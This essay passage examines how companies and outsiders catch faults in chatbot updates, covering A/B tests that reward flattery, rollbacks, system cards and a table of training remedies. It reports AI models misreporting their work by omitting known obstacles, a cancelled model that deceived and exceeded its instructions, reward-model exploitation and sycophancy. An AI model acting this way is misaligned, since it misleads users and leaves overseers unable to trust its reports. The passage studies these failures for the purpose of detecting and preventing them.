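Experts who talk to a new model can notice a fault that nobody has named yet, as some of OpenAI's testers did with GPT‑4o. But they can hold only a small number of conversations. If 20 experts each hold 50 conversations, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of never appearing. They would need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Experts also can't easily reproduce what happens to someone who confides in a chatbot for months.

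An A/B test covers far more conversations, but it usually measures approval. Suppose users' approval of an answer is *q* + *b*, where *q* is its real quality and *b* is whatever else they like about it, such as flattery. The test then measures

$$\Delta\text{approval} = \Delta q + \Delta b$$

where Δ means the change from the old version to the new one. If an update lowers quality by 1 and raises the appeal of flattery by 3, the test shows a gain of 2, however many users take part. If the company also trained the model to raise *q* + *b*, we'd expect a good result whichever part went up, so the result can't show that the training signal was sound.

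An A/B test can catch a model that has exploited its reward model without pleasing users. This happened with version 12 of Meta's AI characters, which the reward model scored highly but users didn't like. The test is a better check if the company also measures something other than approval, such as whether code ran, or has experts grade a random sample of the conversations for accuracy.

Gradual release limits how many people a bad update can reach while the company watches for complaints and technical failures. It helps catch rare faults that appear only in ordinary use. But a fault that affects few people may look like background noise, as Anthropic's routing bug did when it affected 0.8% of requests. Monitoring can also miss a fault that people like, because they don't complain about it.

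Rollback limits how long a bad version does harm, but only after another check has found the problem, and only if the company has kept a good earlier version. When OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT‑4o, the version it restored was also too sycophantic. Restoring the old weights also doesn't undo the effects of advice that people have already followed, or remove the bad version's answers from the training data for the next version.

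### What outsiders can track

Researchers and business customers can run some of these checks themselves. The most reliable method is to ask two dated snapshots the same questions on the same day, with the same settings. Asking each snapshot twice shows how much its answers vary by chance. The questions need a balanced mix of correct answers, unlike those in the 2023 test that used only prime numbers. The researchers who ran that test urged companies that depend on chatbots to keep monitoring them in this way.

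The method fails when updates are unannounced, because the old version is gone before anyone knows to compare it with the new one. Researchers who saved the old version's answers can still show that the service has changed, but they can't ask it new questions to find out why. If they test monthly, they won't know which day the change happened or whether several changes occurred together.

Users' memories are a poor substitute for monitoring. One Reddit user in the study by Noshin and colleagues remembered GPT‑4o as objective in April 2025 and too agreeable after May, but OpenAI withdrew the model's most flattering version in April.

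The model a tester selects may not be the one that answers. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's safety filters sent some prompts intended for Claude Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the company's coding tool, only a separate log recorded the switch, so testers who didn't search the logs could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. Through the API, the same prompts produced a refusal by default.

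Developers' own figures don't provide a continuous record either. OpenAI warns that the scores it shows for older models may come from later versions of them, and that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable because the tests and graders change.

Some updates now come with better documentation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares an October update of ChatGPT's default model with the August version, though it appeared 24 days after the update. The following autumn, the company updated two models without changing their names and published a separate card for the update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026). Outsiders still have to trust the company's results, but they know that the model changed and when.

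### What developers publish, and what stops a release

The latest system cards contain many tests of reliability. For GPT‑6 Astra, OpenAI tested factual errors, health answers, and long conversations with simulated users about mental health and emotional reliance. It also tested whether the model admits that its search tool isn't working. GPT‑5.6 Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra's behaviour raised about half as many serious flags as Sol's.

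Sycophancy is less prominent in OpenAI's September card than it was in the GPT‑5 card. The table of contents lists no heading that names it in the sections on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment. The tests of emotional reliance cover part of the problem, but a chatbot could pass them and still praise a bad business plan. Anthropic does report on sycophancy for Claude Sonnet 5. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the sections of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 card on honesty, an automated audit of behaviour, pilot use and testing by the British government's AI Security Institute.

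Poor results on behaviour tests can now stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT‑6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. But the model scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. The journalist Jasper Jackson (2026) discusses this account in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. He gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects that a private company was left to make it.

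Other bad results don't stop a release. Seven weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT‑6.2 Astra and Sol, although both were more likely than GPT‑6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A user who relies on such a report could believe that a job had gone smoothly when it hadn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the company disclosed this tendency, and that it adjusted the models' refusals after finding that they had become easier to manipulate into giving dangerous help.

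These decisions show that the company weighs a bad result against the rest of the evidence. They concerned deception, overstepping and misuse, however, so they don't show whether a poor sycophancy score alone would block an update. Outsiders usually learn of such decisions after the company has made them.

### Comparing the remedies

Monitoring finds a fault after training has produced it. Several remedies try to prevent the fault by changing what the model learns from.

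| Remedy | How it helps | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward outcomes that can be checked | Takes opinion out of the reward | Good: models became more accurate and their errors misled fewer people | Many requests have no checkable outcome, and models exploit weak checks |
| Use a separate, frozen judge | Stops a model from corrupting the judge of its own work | Limited: simulated shopping with a small model | The judge can still believe a polite user |
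| Ignore unclear reactions | Keeps doubtful lessons out of training | Limited: a stricter judge accepted far fewer failures in the same simulation | May leave too little to learn from |
| Limit the weight of user ratings | Lets other rewards outvote a bias | Moderate: Meta's model lost less helpfulness with a lower weight on hearts | The safe weight varies by topic, and Meta didn't report factual accuracy |
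| Measure long-term satisfaction | Gives people time to discover a mistake | Weak: OpenAI has said it is developing such measures | People who regret following the advice may never return |
| Add human review | Lets someone with expertise check the answer | Moderate: OpenAI worked with over 170 mental health experts and reports 65–80% fewer poor answers to people in distress | Slow, costly, and reviewers can share users' biases |

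The evidence is strongest for checkable rewards, which should come first wherever they are possible, as with code and arithmetic. For questions they can't settle, such as whether someone should leave their partner, giving user ratings a low weight and adding expert review looks most promising. Experts can identify flattery, and the low weight keeps users' approval from overriding the experts' judgment. Nobody has published a test of this combination against the alternatives.

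A frozen judge and a rule for ignoring unclear reactions solve only the problem of misreading what users meant, and don't help when a user clearly and sincerely approves of a wrong answer. Pooling feedback from several audiences reduces bias specific to one audience, but not bias they all share.

### The case for fewer checks

OpenAI monitors GPT‑6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, and says this takes significant computing power. Expert review costs more per conversation, and small companies may not be able to afford either kind of check.

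More tests also mean more false alarms. At the 5% level, a harmless update has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse on any one test. If a company runs 20 independent tests and blocks every update that fails one, it will block about 40% of its harmless updates.

The most serious objection to testing updates before release is that delay harms users too. Suppose 19 updates in 20 improve 0.5% of answers, and the other makes 5% of answers worse. If the company tests each update for a week, users miss improvements equal to 3.3% of one day's answers per update, on average. If it doesn't test, but notices and reverses a bad update after ten days, the damage averages 2.5% of one day's answers per update, so by this count the company should skip the tests.

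But if the fault stays hidden for 60 days, the average damage rises to 15%, and testing is worth the delay even if it catches only a quarter of the bad updates. People tend to notice annoying faults quickly, even without much testing. Flattery and convincing errors can stay hidden for months, so extra checks are most useful for catching them. The calculation also counts every bad answer equally, although a wrong answer about medicines can do far more harm than a clumsy email.

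Cursor's cycle takes five hours, so testing doesn't have to take a week. A company can also fix an urgent fault without retraining, and keep the slower checks for updates that change what the model has learned from its users.
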